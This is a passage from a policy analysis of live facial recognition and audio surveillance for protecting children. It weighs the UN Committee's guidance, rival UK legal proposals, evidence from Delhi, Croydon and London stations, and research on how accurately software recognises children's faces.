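In *Bogus “Aggression Detectors” Are Audio-Recording People In Public*, Stanley (2019) called for a ban on these detectors in schools. They are microphones with software meant to detect aggressive voices, and hundreds of schools, hospitals and other public places had installed them. The system let administrators keep snippets of conversation indefinitely. Stanley gave the example of a private conversation with a relative in a hospital lobby, where a sound recording could reveal far more than a silent video. He feared that pupils would speak less freely in the corridors. He also warned that someone could identify the speakers by combining the recordings with databases of voiceprints, the vocal equivalent of face templates.

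The detectors made many mistakes, but even one that made no mistakes could save what people were saying around each genuine shout. Human review makes this worse, because someone checking a sound alert may have to listen to a stranger's conversation, whereas an officer checking a face alert compares two pictures.

The argument is much weaker against a gunshot detector that reports only a time and a place and keeps no audio. New software could turn the detector into a recorder, which is a reason to inspect such devices or to build them so that they cannot transmit speech. A microphone that records and transcribes everything, by contrast, is objectionable even when it works as its operator intends.

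### What the United Nations standards require

The Convention on the Rights of the Child, a treaty that almost every country except the United States has ratified, protects children's privacy and obliges governments to protect them from violence and abuse. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, explained how it applies to digital technology in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights* (2021). Power Law's *UN Committee adopts General Comment on children’s digital rights* (2021) explains that a general comment guides states in interpreting and implementing a treaty. General comments carry authority but, unlike the treaty, do not bind governments.

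The committee accepts interference with a child's privacy only if it is provided for by law, serves a legitimate purpose, uses as little data as possible, is proportionate and is designed to observe the child's best interests. Organisations that collect data for one purpose should not use it for another. Digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or carried out without the knowledge of the child or, for very young children, a parent. Whoever carries it out should always consider the least intrusive means. The committee names streets, schools and shops among the places that need strong privacy rules.

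Scanning every child in a shopping street every day is hard to reconcile with this guidance. The software processes the face of every child who passes, whether or not the child is on the police's list, which weakens the argument supporters might make that the search is not indiscriminate. A sign beside the van also does not inform a nine-year-old who cannot understand it.

The guidance does not require a ban, however. The committee tells governments to protect children from sexual exploitation and investigate such crimes, and it warns that privacy law should not arbitrarily limit a child's right to protection. It asks them to consider strictly limited measures for detecting child sexual abuse, even in encrypted messages. The guidance mentions a right to object to surveillance in shops, schools and care settings, but not to police surveillance in the street. If a specific law allowed the police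 to scan faces at one station for a few hours to find an abducted six-year-old, the search could plausibly meet all the committee's tests.

In 2021, in a statement quoted by Privacy International, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for moratoriums on technology such as live facial recognition until governments could ensure that its use "cannot violate human rights". A moratorium is formally temporary, but if searching people without suspicion is itself a violation, no live system that scans a crowd could meet this condition, and the moratorium would amount to a ban on such systems.

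## The case for limited use under specific law

Some people think the police should be allowed to scan strangers' faces to find an abducted child, but not to find someone who missed a court hearing over a minor offence. They consider every scan a real intrusion, even if it is later deleted, but think a serious enough purpose can justify scanning people who are not under suspicion. They want Parliament, not the police, to decide which purposes are serious enough.

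The public seems to distinguish between purposes in a similar way, though more leniently. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, cites a government survey of 3,920 people in which almost nine in ten accepted live facial recognition against terrorism and murder, but only 56% against antisocial behaviour.

### Why police guidance is not enough

National guidance already tells police forces to announce deployments in advance. According to Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the announcement is in practice a social media post on the morning of the deployment. One such post, about Croydon, had 350 views after two days. Liberty also found that every Metropolitan Police watchlist in 2025 contained between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation between Woolwich and Wembley, on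 opposite sides of London. The lists would probably have varied more if officers had chosen names to suit each place.

Liberty's most troubling example is the software that police forces used for retrospective searches of the national police database. At some settings, its false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Journalists found that the police knew this and successfully lobbied to use those settings anyway.

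The courts have not ruled out letting the police write their own guidance on facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of facial recognition cameras unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Metropolitan Police's later policy survived a challenge in the High Court. But a force can rewrite its own policy after a court has accepted it, whereas only Parliament can change an Act.

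An Act that left the details to codes of practice might not help much. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, points out that such codes are not usually directly enforceable. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO asks for specific rules in the Act itself and warns that a law general enough to cover every future technology might add little to existing data protection law. Others reply that a law about particular technologies would soon be out of date. But purposes change more slowly than equipment, so an Act could list the permitted purposes and leave the technical standards to codes.

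### Five designs

The government's consultation, which closed in February 2026, drew several detailed proposals. Liberty wrote one reluctantly, complaining that the government never asked whether the police should use facial recognition at all. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wrote another, and Gikay wrote the most permissive. A fourth, *Government consultation on a new legal framework*, comes from Oswald, McCartney and colleagues at PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on the use of AI in criminal justice. They would make it an offence to use the technology outside the conditions of the Act. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, proposes much the same in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), but his submission shares some of their wording, so the two are not independent support for the idea.

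**Purposes.** Liberty would copy the European Union's AI Act, which lets police use live facial recognition only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Liberty would also ban it completely at protests. JUSTICE would limit use to serious harm, excluding breaches of local orders against nuisance behaviour. Webster would allow intrusive technology only for "very serious offences". Gikay would also exclude minor offences, because he fears that officers would pursue many petty crimes to improve their figures. But he would let the police add minor offenders to a watchlist if the operation was mainly aimed at serious ones. This is a large loophole, since a few murder suspects could justify a deployment that mostly found people wanted for minor offences.

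**Authorisation.** The designs differ most on who should approve a deployment. Liberty wants a judge or another independent authority to approve every live use, and JUSTICE also wants independent approval in advance. Oswald and colleagues would require a regulator to separately approve the underlying science, the particular equipment and the proposed use. Webster says a regulator should authorise high-risk activities in advance but should judge types of technology rather than individual systems, so it is unclear whether he wants it to approve each deployment.

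Gikay would let police superintendents continue to make most decisions, and would require independent approval only for offences normally considered too minor to justify facial recognition. He says there is no evidence that the present system works badly, but London's watchlists are nearly identical, which suggests some problems with it.

Under Liberty's rules, officers would draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, based on intelligence that the people on it might be at the location. They would announce the deployment 14 days ahead, except in urgent cases, and put up signs far enough away for people to avoid the cameras. Gikay would require publication only after the deployment. Two weeks' notice would make it as easy for wanted people to avoid the cameras as for anyone else.

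Liberty proposes the clearest rule for children. The police could put a child on a watchlist only because of safeguarding concerns or a serious risk of harm, so they could not list an 11-year-old sought for causing a nuisance. JUSTICE would make the effect on children one factor in deciding whether a deployment is justified. This would protect young passers-by as well as children on the watchlist, but less firmly than Liberty's rule would protect listed children.

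All five want a regulator to set testing standards. Interviewees told Oswald and colleagues that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a project's budget, which tempts forces to rely on the supplier's assurances. A national regulator could test a product once for all 43 forces in England and Wales. The researchers also want it to examine how officers use the software, citing observations that officers who disagreed about a match usually ended up accepting the computer's result. Webster wants testing to continue after deployment.

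**Private users.** Page (2026), in *Two cameras, two rules*, argues that the new law should cover private cameras as well as police ones, because both scan people in public places. JUSTICE, Webster and the PROBabLE Futures researchers agree, at least where a business uses facial recognition against crime. Gikay would leave shops to data protection law, because they lack the state's coercive powers and the regulator can already take action against them. Liberty also prefers separate rules for businesses, but would apply the police rules to anything a business passes to the police. That would cover the most serious consequences of a match, such as arrest, but a shop could still wrongly throw out a teenager without involving the police.

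### A missing girl at a railway station

Suppose a 14-year-old girl leaves home for school and never arrives. At 3 p.m. a friend tells the police that the girl plans to meet an older man and take an evening train with him. Officers want to place cameras at the station entrance and add her photograph to the watchlist. All five designs could allow this, but under different conditions.

| Design | Does her case qualify? | Who approves? | What else must the police do? |
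|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Yes, as a search for a specific missing person | An independent authority; in an emergency, officers may start first and apply within 24 hours | Show why they expect her at the station; put up signs |
| JUSTICE | Yes, if they can show a risk of serious harm | An independent body, in advance | Assess the effect on human rights, including those of other children; publish a record |
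| Webster | Yes, if the Act includes safeguarding, as he recommends | An independent regulator, for the type of use if not for each search | Document the reasons; use independently evaluated technology |
| Gikay | Yes, with no test of seriousness | A police superintendent | Publish details afterwards |
| Oswald and colleagues | Yes, if the Act covers missing people, as they recommend | A regulator, in advance or, in an emergency, afterwards | Use equipment that the regulator has certified |

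Under Liberty's rules, the police could have the cameras running by four o'clock. They would have until the next afternoon to ask for approval, and would have to switch them off at once if the authority refused. By then the train would have left, whether or not she was on it. In a case this urgent, independent approval would mostly be a check on what the police had already done.

The PROBabLE Futures researchers also suggest approving classes of use in advance. A regulator could, for example, decide once that police may search stations for missing children at high risk of exploitation, and set conditions. Officers would then only need to check that a child's case met those conditions. This would be as quick as asking a superintendent for approval, and someone outside the police would have set the limits.

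If the friend had said nothing, the proposals would differ more. Police with no idea where the girl was might want cameras at every station in the city. Liberty's rule would forbid this because officers would have no particular reason to expect her at any of them. JUSTICE's rules would require grounds tied to the place. Gikay's exemption for missing children has no such limit. He argues that these searches pose little risk to other people because nobody is accused of a crime. His argument is persuasive for searches of stored photographs, but live cameras scan just as many passers-by when police are looking for a child as when they are looking for a thief, and a false alert could still lead officers to stop the wrong girl.

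The police might also want to use the same cameras to look for the 16,000 people on their usual watchlist. Liberty would require a reason for each name, so the girl's disappearance could not justify the rest of the list.

A badly drafted Act could fail to cover the search for a child who has run away from home. The consultation proposed rules for "law enforcement purposes", using a definition that covers crime and threats to public security. Running away is not a crime, so Liberty thinks the definition appears to exclude searches for missing people. The ICO also wants the Act to cover these searches. Otherwise, the kind of search that most people find easiest to support might have no specific rules.

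### Would the limits hold?

Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, argues that no law could make live facial recognition safe enough. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the safeguards in the EU's AI Act "at best vague and at worst circumventable", whereas Liberty wants to copy them.

The British proposals are also somewhat vague. Webster insists that the Act must define "seriousness of harm", but does not offer a definition. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statute and an independent oversight body. Webster welcomed the plan, but the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) says it lacks detail on how to measure necessity and proportionality, and on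 who will judge individual uses. Careful drafting could fix much of this, for example by listing specific crimes instead of using a less clear phrase such as "serious harm".

It is harder to stop the police from getting around the law. Officers could avoid the need for advance approval by calling every search urgent. The police have ignored legal limits before. According to Liberty, they still hold photographs of people they arrested but never charged, almost 15 years after they should have deleted them.

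Webster and the PROBabLE Futures researchers would respond with penalties, enforced by a regulator that could inspect forces, order them to comply and prosecute. Statewatch itself suggests, as a fallback, an independent body that would approve or refuse each request and publish the numbers. The public would at least find out if that body approved a thousand requests in a row, or if the police labelled most of them urgent. A ban would also depend on the police obeying it, though breaches would be easier to spot because no live camera would have a lawful use.

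### Would approval take too long?

Supporters of wide use fear that paperwork will delay officers while a child is in danger. This concern is fairly easy to address for urgent searches, since Liberty, the PROBabLE Futures researchers and Gikay all accept that approval can sometimes come afterwards. Liberty adds that British police and intelligence agencies already need outside approval for other intrusive methods. Some warrants require the agreement of both a minister and a judicial commissioner.

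The objection is more serious for routine deployments, because an understaffed regulator could delay them for months. Webster describes such a failure in his own office. Only the Biometrics Commissioner may decide certain police applications to keep biometric data, and a considerable backlog built up during a long period when the post was vacant. He wants the law to let deputies make these decisions. That would help only if the government also paid for enough staff.

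Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, agrees in his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the present law gives confidence to neither the police nor the public. But he urges caution about a single detailed Act, because nobody has yet settled how to classify new techniques or how far analysing people's online data intrudes on their privacy. He also warns that regulation could stifle police use of tools, such as AI, that many people take for granted in their own work. He suggests that a regulator could give provisional permission for a new technology, review how it worked, and then decide whether to extend the permission. The police would not have to wait for Parliament, but an official would make the first decision about a new form of surveillance, and the police might already depend on it by the time Parliament debated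 it.

### Where the three positions part

Anyone certain that it is wrong to check people without suspicion will support a ban whatever the benefits. For everyone else, the choice between wide use, limited use and a ban depends largely on five groups of questions.

1. How often do the cameras find missing children, or people who harm children, whom the police would not have found in time by other means? If the answer is hardly ever, a ban costs little. If it is often, people still have to decide how many strangers the police may scan for each child they find.

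2. How accurately does the software recognise children, whose faces change as they grow? There is also a judgment to make about errors, because a threshold low enough to catch most missing children will lead officers to stop more of the wrong ones.

3. What do microphones in public places detect, and how much speech do they keep? The British proposals concentrate on cameras. Webster includes voices among the biometric data that the law should cover, yet says that all the technologies under discussion start with a surveillance camera. The moral question is whether overhearing a child is a worse intrusion than scanning her face.

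4. Can a passer-by, a pupil or a shopper refuse in practice? If not, it matters whether consent is necessary at all. The police do not ask permission to look at a crowd, but a school that wants a template of a child's face may owe her and her parents a real choice.

5. Do the systems stay within their original purpose, and do people behave differently when cameras can identify them? Supporters of limited use are betting that legal limits will last. If the limits tend to erode, people must decide whether the risk to everyone later is a good enough reason to give up a search that might save a child now.

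## Does facial recognition find missing children and people who harm them?

British police can show that live facial recognition leads them to wanted adults, but they have published far less about missing children. In other countries, the clearest recoveries of children came from comparing stored photographs rather than scanning faces in the street. Many of the quoted figures also overstate the benefit, for example by counting matches that nobody had checked or arrests that officers might have made a week later anyway.

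### Delhi's 2,930 matches

Supporters often cite a Delhi police trial from April 2018, which used facial recognition software to compare photographs of about 45,000 children living in children's homes with the records of missing children on a national web portal. Between 6 and 10 April the software recognised 2,930 of them, according to a government affidavit that NDTV reported. The trial began only after the Delhi High Court threatened the central government with contempt proceedings for withholding the portal's data. Officials handed over records of about 700,000 missing children within hours of the threat.

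The press soon treated the matches as rescues. *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days* (Hudson, 2018) told British police officers that thousands of children were "being reunited with their families". The affidavit stated only that the police had established identities, and that the ministry had passed the data on for further work and would inform the court of the outcome later. A match of this kind is a lead, and somebody still has to find the family, confirm that the child is theirs and take the child home.

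Some of the leads were probably wrong. Comparing each of 45,000 photographs with 700,000 records takes 31.5 billion comparisons. When tested on adults, London's system made about one false match in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of that size would produce roughly 500 false matches.

In January 2019 the High Court asked what the software had achieved. The judges called it "most unacceptable" that the software had "not helped in cracking any missing children case", according to Business Standard's *Unacceptable that facial recognition software was not helpful in missing kids cases* (2019). Of the 19,916 children who had gone missing from Delhi over three years, 14,756 were back with their families and 5,160 were still missing.

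The 2,930 matches are hard to reconcile with the absence of solved cases. Perhaps few of the matches proved correct when checked, or many were of children from other parts of India, since the portal was national and the judges were discussing children missing from Delhi. Neither the government nor the police said how many children went home as a result of the trial, so the published accounts do not show which explanation, if either, is right.

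The judges did not identify a technical cause. But the police had told the same court in August 2018 that the software was about 2% accurate, and in 2019 the ministry put its accuracy below 1% and said it could not even tell boys from girls. Other failures did not involve the software. India TV reported that parents had been unable to use the portal or get proper help with it, and that the draft search procedure did not distinguish between age groups. If parents cannot register a missing child, the software has no record to match. The hearing arose from a petition by a father whose 13-year-old daughter had disappeared in July 2014 and was still missing.

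### Matches that led to a child

Later cases suggest that facial recognition can help find missing children with better software than Delhi's. In 2020 Darpan, a photograph-matching tool that police in the southern state of Telangana had built, linked a boy in a children's home in Assam with a boy who had gone missing in Uttar Pradesh five years earlier. His family identified him and brought him home. This single success does not show how many searches failed.

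In China's best-known case, kidnappers took two-year-old Mao Yin in Xi'an in 1988. Police used a childhood photograph to simulate his adult face and searched a national database for similar faces. They also had a tip about a man in Sichuan who had bought a child in the 1980s, and a DNA test confirmed the identification in 2020. It is hard to tell how much the face search contributed. The same is true of a 2021 national campaign in which Chinese police reported finding roughly 11,000 missing and abducted children, because DNA matching was central to it.

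Investigators have also used facial recognition to identify children in images of sexual abuse. In a three-week operation in 2023, the American agency Homeland Security Investigations reported 311 probable identifications of previously unknown victims, using facial recognition together with other tools. Because these identifications were only probable, the same caution applies as in Delhi. Still, this use helps investigators look directly for children who are being harmed, often when nobody has reported them missing.

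None of these cases depended on a child walking down a particular street at a particular time, and officers could spend days checking a match before approaching anyone. The evidence therefore supports retrospective searches for children much better than it supports live cameras.

### Have live cameras found missing children?

Facial recognition has found at least one missing child, a 14-year-old girl in South Wales, if the British government's account is right. *When Cameras Recognise Hope*, an article on the business website Under30CEO, is weaker evidence. It says officers in South Wales located a missing person during operations in autumn 2024, but does not give the person's age.

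Police forces' deployment registers don't contain enough detail to work out how many missing children facial recognition has found in Britain. Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has columns for faces seen, alerts, arrests, other outcomes and alerts that led to no action. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) uses much the same columns. A missing girl whom officers found and took home would presumably be counted under "other", along with a man whom officers stopped and dealt with without arresting him. A separate column for missing children would fix this. It is odd that forces don't have one, since finding missing children is among the most popular reasons for having the cameras.

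It is also unclear how often the police use facial recognition to look for missing children. Wilding and Dathan, in *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12*, counted at least 1,600 appearances by under-18s on the watchlists of six forces. The forces did not say why the children were listed, so the count may include both missing children and suspects. Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists* reports that Hampshire's police force said it would use the technology to find high-risk missing people, many of them under 18.

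Hertfordshire police published a full log for a music festival in May 2026. The watchlist held 1,110 images, including seven of teenagers, all of whom the police wanted for offences or on a warrant. The operators left the log's category for missing people blank. The cameras detected 6,163 faces, and the log records no alerts. The software also crashed and was down for almost an hour. One afternoon in one county proves little about national practice, but one might expect officers to look for missing teenagers at a festival full of young people.

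Missing children can be hard to find with facial recognition partly because police may not have a suitable photograph. London's watchlist consists mainly of custody images because stills from security cameras are not accurate enough, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A child who has never been arrested has no custody image, so officers have to get a clear picture from her family or school. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* tells them to consider whether an older image can still trigger an alert if the face has changed.

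The child also has to pass a camera while it is switched on. In their Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, which implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months. If a missing girl had walked along the high street at a random moment in that period, the chance that the cameras were running would have been roughly one in 40. Her chances would be better by day, and much better if officers had a tip about where she was going, like the friend's tip about the evening train.

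São Paulo's city government reports how many missing people it locates through Smart Sampa, a network of tens of thousands of street cameras with facial recognition. By 2025 it had counted dozens. This is evidence that live cameras can find missing people when a city installs enough of them, but the count includes adults as well as children, and there is nothing to compare it with. Most missing people turn up within days, so some of those the cameras flagged would have come home anyway. To measure the benefit, the city would need to know how much sooner it found them, or how many similar people it failed to find in districts without cameras.

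### Croydon's arrests

The Croydon pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras on lampposts at both ends of the high street. The Metropolitan Police announcement *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, more than 470,000 passers-by and one false alert. The 173 people arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and 37 of the arrests were for breaches of court conditions. The announcement does not mention any missing children.

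Some of these people would probably have stayed free without the cameras. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years after failing to attend court over an assault in 2004. A man wanted for voyeurism had avoided arrest for more than six months. It is less clear that a man wanted for a rape in Croydon during the pilot would have stayed free, since detectives would already have been looking for him and might have arrested him soon. Even so, an arrest a week earlier could prevent another rape. Because some of those arrested might have been caught anyway, 173 arrests is an upper limit on how many wanted people the pilot caught who would otherwise have escaped.

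Croydon's fixed cameras produced 3.7 arrests for every 10,000 faces scanned. This was slightly higher than the 2025 rate for live facial recognition across London, which was about three per 10,000 according to South East Londoner's figures.

Officers on a facial recognition deployment also make arrests without an alert. Surrey Police count these separately. In Woking in November 2025, their system scanned 8,851 faces and produced no alerts, but officers on the deployment arrested someone for rape and theft and dealt with four thefts. If a force reported only total arrests, facial recognition would appear to have led to arrests like this one.

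### Croydon's fall in crime

Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences classed as violence against women and girls were 21% lower. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced plans for a law. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, cited the fall as evidence of how powerful the tool is.

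But crime in a town rises and falls for many reasons. The police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a bad period tend to improve somewhat whatever anyone does. Officers were on the street during every operation, which may deter crime even without the software. The council was also running its own campaign at the same time. In the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, the borough's mayor links the cameras to a "zero-tolerance approach" to disorder. The year before also included facial recognition, since the force had already used it in Croydon and gave the success of those deployments as a reason for choosing the town.

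The cameras were also off for about 98% of the six months, so deterrence during their 100 hours of operation could hardly have lowered the total for the whole period by a tenth. If the cameras caused the fall, they must have done so less directly, perhaps because the arrests removed a few prolific offenders or because people stayed wary on days when the cameras were off. The arrests are the more plausible explanation because a small number of people commit a large share of street crime, but the police would need to show that the people they arrested were among them.

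HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* reported a 12% fall after three months, which was larger than the fall reported for the full six months, so the fall in the second three months must have been smaller. That might be chance, or offenders might have learned to avoid the cameras. Some crime may also have moved to neighbouring streets, which a figure for the area around the cameras would not include.

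A comparison with similar towns would make it much easier to judge the cameras' effect. If crime fell by 10.5% in Croydon and by 9% over the same months in town centres with no cameras, the cameras could account for about 1.5 percentage points of the fall. If crime rose by 3% elsewhere, Croydon's result would be more impressive than the police have claimed. (The figures for other towns are invented.) The Metropolitan Police have credited the technology with helping to reduce murders across London, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. If serious violence was falling across the capital, it is more important to know how much of Croydon's fall was specific to Croydon.

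The best test would be to list suitable high streets, put cameras in a randomly chosen half and send the same number of officers to all of them. Any lasting difference between the two halves would then be the effect of the technology. Police forces have tested patrols in crime hotspots this way, so the idea is practical, but they have run their facial recognition "trials" differently. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* describes research by Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li on ten trials that the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019. These were live operations against people the police wanted, in which they made arrests. They could show that the equipment worked in a street, but not what would have happened there without it.

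The Metropolitan Police had not released their full evaluation of facial recognition in Croydon when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared, although the force had helped to run a workshop on evaluating the technology in 2023. Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald (2023) reported in *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* that facial recognition has many purposes and therefore many possible benefits. An arrest rate can measure one of these benefits, but it doesn't show whether the cameras would find a missing child.

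In the most useful controlled study, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020. The cities' police forces adopted facial recognition in different years, and rates of homicide and other serious violence fell in cities that had adopted it relative to those that had not yet done so. This comparison accounts for national trends, unlike a before-and-after figure for one town, but it is less able to rule out that police forces buying facial recognition were also improving in other ways. American police in those years mostly searched stored images after a crime, so the result is some evidence that such searches reduce violence, but only weak evidence about live cameras. The study did not measure child abuse or recoveries of missing children.

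### Half a million faces at London stations

British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at large London railway stations in February 2026. By late September they had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The cameras had produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

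Croydon's cameras scanned slightly fewer people and led to 173 arrests. The watchlists are a more likely explanation for the gap than the similarity threshold, which both forces set at 0.64. The Metropolitan Police search for about 17,000 people, whereas British Transport Police listed only people of interest to their own force, used only their own custody images and concentrated on serious offences. Station crowds come from all over the country, so a traveller is also less likely to be on a local list than someone shopping on their own high street. British Transport Police also marked alternative routes for people who did not want to be scanned, and wanted people could use these too.

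Opponents can fairly cite this as evidence that live recognition sometimes achieves nothing, but it does not show that the cameras fail to find missing children at stations, because at the start nobody was using them to look for any. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) states that watchlists would not include missing people until the force had completed further assessments. The force's later *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) excludes all children under 13 from watchlists for the whole trial, because the force could not get the legal advice it required quickly enough. An abducted six-year-old's face therefore could not have triggered an alert at these stations.

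This gap is strange because supporters so often use a station as their example when they argue for cameras. British Transport Police moved the trial into Underground stations in August and extended it to November, according to the force's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. The force has promised a full assessment at the end. Unless it added missing people to the watchlist in the later months, the assessment will provide no evidence on the argument that the public finds most persuasive.

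### What a stop of a sex offender reveals

Police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival arrested seven of the 86 registered sex offenders they stopped. All seven had breached either a civil order or the notification requirements, which oblige offenders to tell police their address and other details. Such breaches differ greatly in how directly they concern a child. An offender who is alone with a six-year-old, as the man at Denmark Hill was, is an immediate danger. Failing to report a new address is at most a sign of danger, but it matters because officers can't supervise an offender if they don't know where he is.

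One of the Croydon arrests was of the second kind. A 55-year-old man had failed to attend a police station as his order required, tried to run when officers stopped him, and received a four-month sentence. The Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that 93 of the 1,035 people they had arrested using live facial recognition since the start of 2024 were registered sex offenders. The register includes people who offended against adults, so not all 93 had necessarily threatened children.

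Officers already visit registered offenders at home, so judging whether the cameras improve supervision requires comparing them with those visits. If officers had spent the same hours on unannounced visits to 86 offenders, they might have found more or fewer than seven breaches. Home visits are better at revealing an undeclared address or a child living in the house, while street cameras are better at catching an offender in forbidden company, as at Denmark Hill. The published figures do not compare the two methods, so they do not show whether seven arrests is a good result for the hours spent. They do show that the cameras recognise registered offenders in a large crowd, which no officer could do from memory.

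### Who abducts and abuses children

Most arguments for live cameras use the example of a child taken by a stranger. Such crimes are rare. An American government study estimated that 105 children in the United States, about one in 700,000, were kidnapped in 2011 by a stranger or slight acquaintance who held them overnight, took them a long way from home, demanded a ransom, or intended to keep or kill them. More than nine in ten were recovered alive.

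Parents abduct children more often than strangers do, usually in a dispute over custody. Live recognition could be useful in these cases because the police know who the parent is, the family has recent photographs, and a parent who wants to leave the country has to pass through a port or an airport. Greater Manchester Police have used it at Manchester Airport, where the cameras scanned 12,113 faces on one day in January 2026, leading to two alerts and one arrest. But border officers already check passports, so live recognition would help most when the parent travels under a false name, or on domestic journeys where nobody checks.

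Most missing children have not been abducted. Ian Acheson, a Home Office director quoted by Biometric Update, notes that 65% of people reported missing in 2023–24 were minors, and that many had left care homes and were at acute risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. A camera at a station might well help find these teenagers, but it would do little about the reasons they left, and a girl whom the police return to the same home may leave again. The adults exploiting her may have no convictions and therefore not be on any watchlist.

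The same problem limits what cameras can do about sexual abuse. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales for the year ending March 2019, adults who had been sexually abused before the age of 16 most often said the abuser was a friend or acquaintance (37%). Another 30% said it was a stranger, a share that includes indecent exposure, which strangers commit relatively often. Most victims had told nobody at the time. An abuser whom nobody has reported is not on the sex offenders register, and much of the abuse takes place in homes, where police cameras do not reach. If a man walks past a facial recognition van with a child he is abusing, and neither of them is on the watchlist, the software deletes both facial templates without alerting the officers.

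## How accurately are children's faces recognised?

A live facial recognition camera can miss a missing child whose photograph is on the watchlist, or mistake another child for her. Both errors are more likely with young children than with adults. Nobody can say how much more likely they are on a live camera in Britain, because the main independent tests included no one under 12. Researchers know more about one-to-one verification, which is an easier task.

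### Why children are harder to recognise

Adults' faces change slowly. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (Deb, Nain and Jain, 2017) cites tests in which commercial software could still verify 99% of adults from photographs taken up to ten and a half years earlier. Children's faces change shape as they grow, so new images of a child match the one on file less closely over time. Very young children also look more alike than adults do, so they are easier to mistake for one another.

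Another cause is the training data. Recognition software learns from its training pictures which differences between faces matter, and most of those pictures show adults. Deb and colleagues measured the effect with FaceNet, a free program trained on about ten million pictures of celebrities. When set to wrongly accept one in 10,000 pairs of different children, it correctly accepted only 43.87% of the pairs that showed the same child. That figure rose to 57.74% after the researchers trained it further on 3,294 pictures of 1,119 other children. The shortage of children's faces therefore explained only part of the problem.

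Police can use a more recent photograph. A family usually has one from last month, whereas a custody image of a 14-year-old may date from when she was 11.

### Photographs taken years apart

Researchers measure the effect of growth by photographing the same children repeatedly and comparing the first picture with later ones. Deb and colleagues did this with 919 children aged 2 to 18. They combined the scores of two face recognition programs, FaceNet and a commercial one, and allowed one false acceptance in 1,000 comparisons. The combined system verified 90.18% of the children after one year and 73.33% after three.

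*Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) used newer software, MagFace, and better photographs. The team, at Clarkson University in New York State, photographed 330 children in school classrooms every six months over eight years. At the same false acceptance rate, MagFace verified 98.52% of pairs of photographs taken up to two years apart and 95.68% of those taken two and a half to four years apart. The rate fell to 87.24% for gaps of up to six years and 71.32% for gaps of up to eight.

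The last figure rests on few children. Only 20 of those first photographed between the ages of 3 and 5 came back after more than six years, and only four of those first photographed at about 12. For the longest gaps, the results were 63.1% for the youngest group, 80.2% for children first photographed at about 6, and 65.6% for those first photographed at about 8. These groups are too small to conclude that six-year-olds have unusually stable faces. The general decline after four years is much better supported, because it appears in every age group.

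The decline may also depend on the software and the children. Singh and colleagues cite a study of Indian children in which two programs verified more than 98% over gaps of up to six years. They suggest the difference could come from the children's ages or from their ethnicity, since most of the Clarkson children were white.

Software has clearly improved. An earlier Clarkson study ran several programs on the same photographs of children, taken up to three years apart. An old version of FaceNet verified 76.0% of pairs, and MagFace verified 94.9%. Because the children were the same, the gain must come from better software.

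### Infants, toddlers and invented faces

Progress is much weaker for the youngest children. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, followed 30 children under 3 for about two years. When both pictures came from the same visit, all four programs tested verified more than 90% of pairs. When the pictures came from visits up to four months apart, MagFace, the best of the four, verified 30.7% of babies first photographed before six months of age and 64.7% of children first photographed between two and a half and three. After 20 to 24 months, these rates were 14.9% and 51.1%.

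The researchers then trained an extra layer of software to ignore the changes that come with time and keep those that distinguish one child from another. For the oldest group, verification after 20 to 24 months rose from 51.1% to 63.6%. The idea is promising but has very little evidence behind it, because they trained on 80% of the children, which left only six for testing across all the age groups. They also report 51.1% for the full set of children, so the results before and after the training may not come from the same children.

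Adding computer-generated faces to the training data produced a larger gain. Hossain and Schuckers (2026), in *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, trained an image generator on photographs of some of the Clarkson schoolchildren and used it to produce new faces. They discarded any that were deformed or too similar to a real child, kept 3,500, and trained MagFace further on these and the real photographs. They tested the result on children whose photographs had not been used to train either program.

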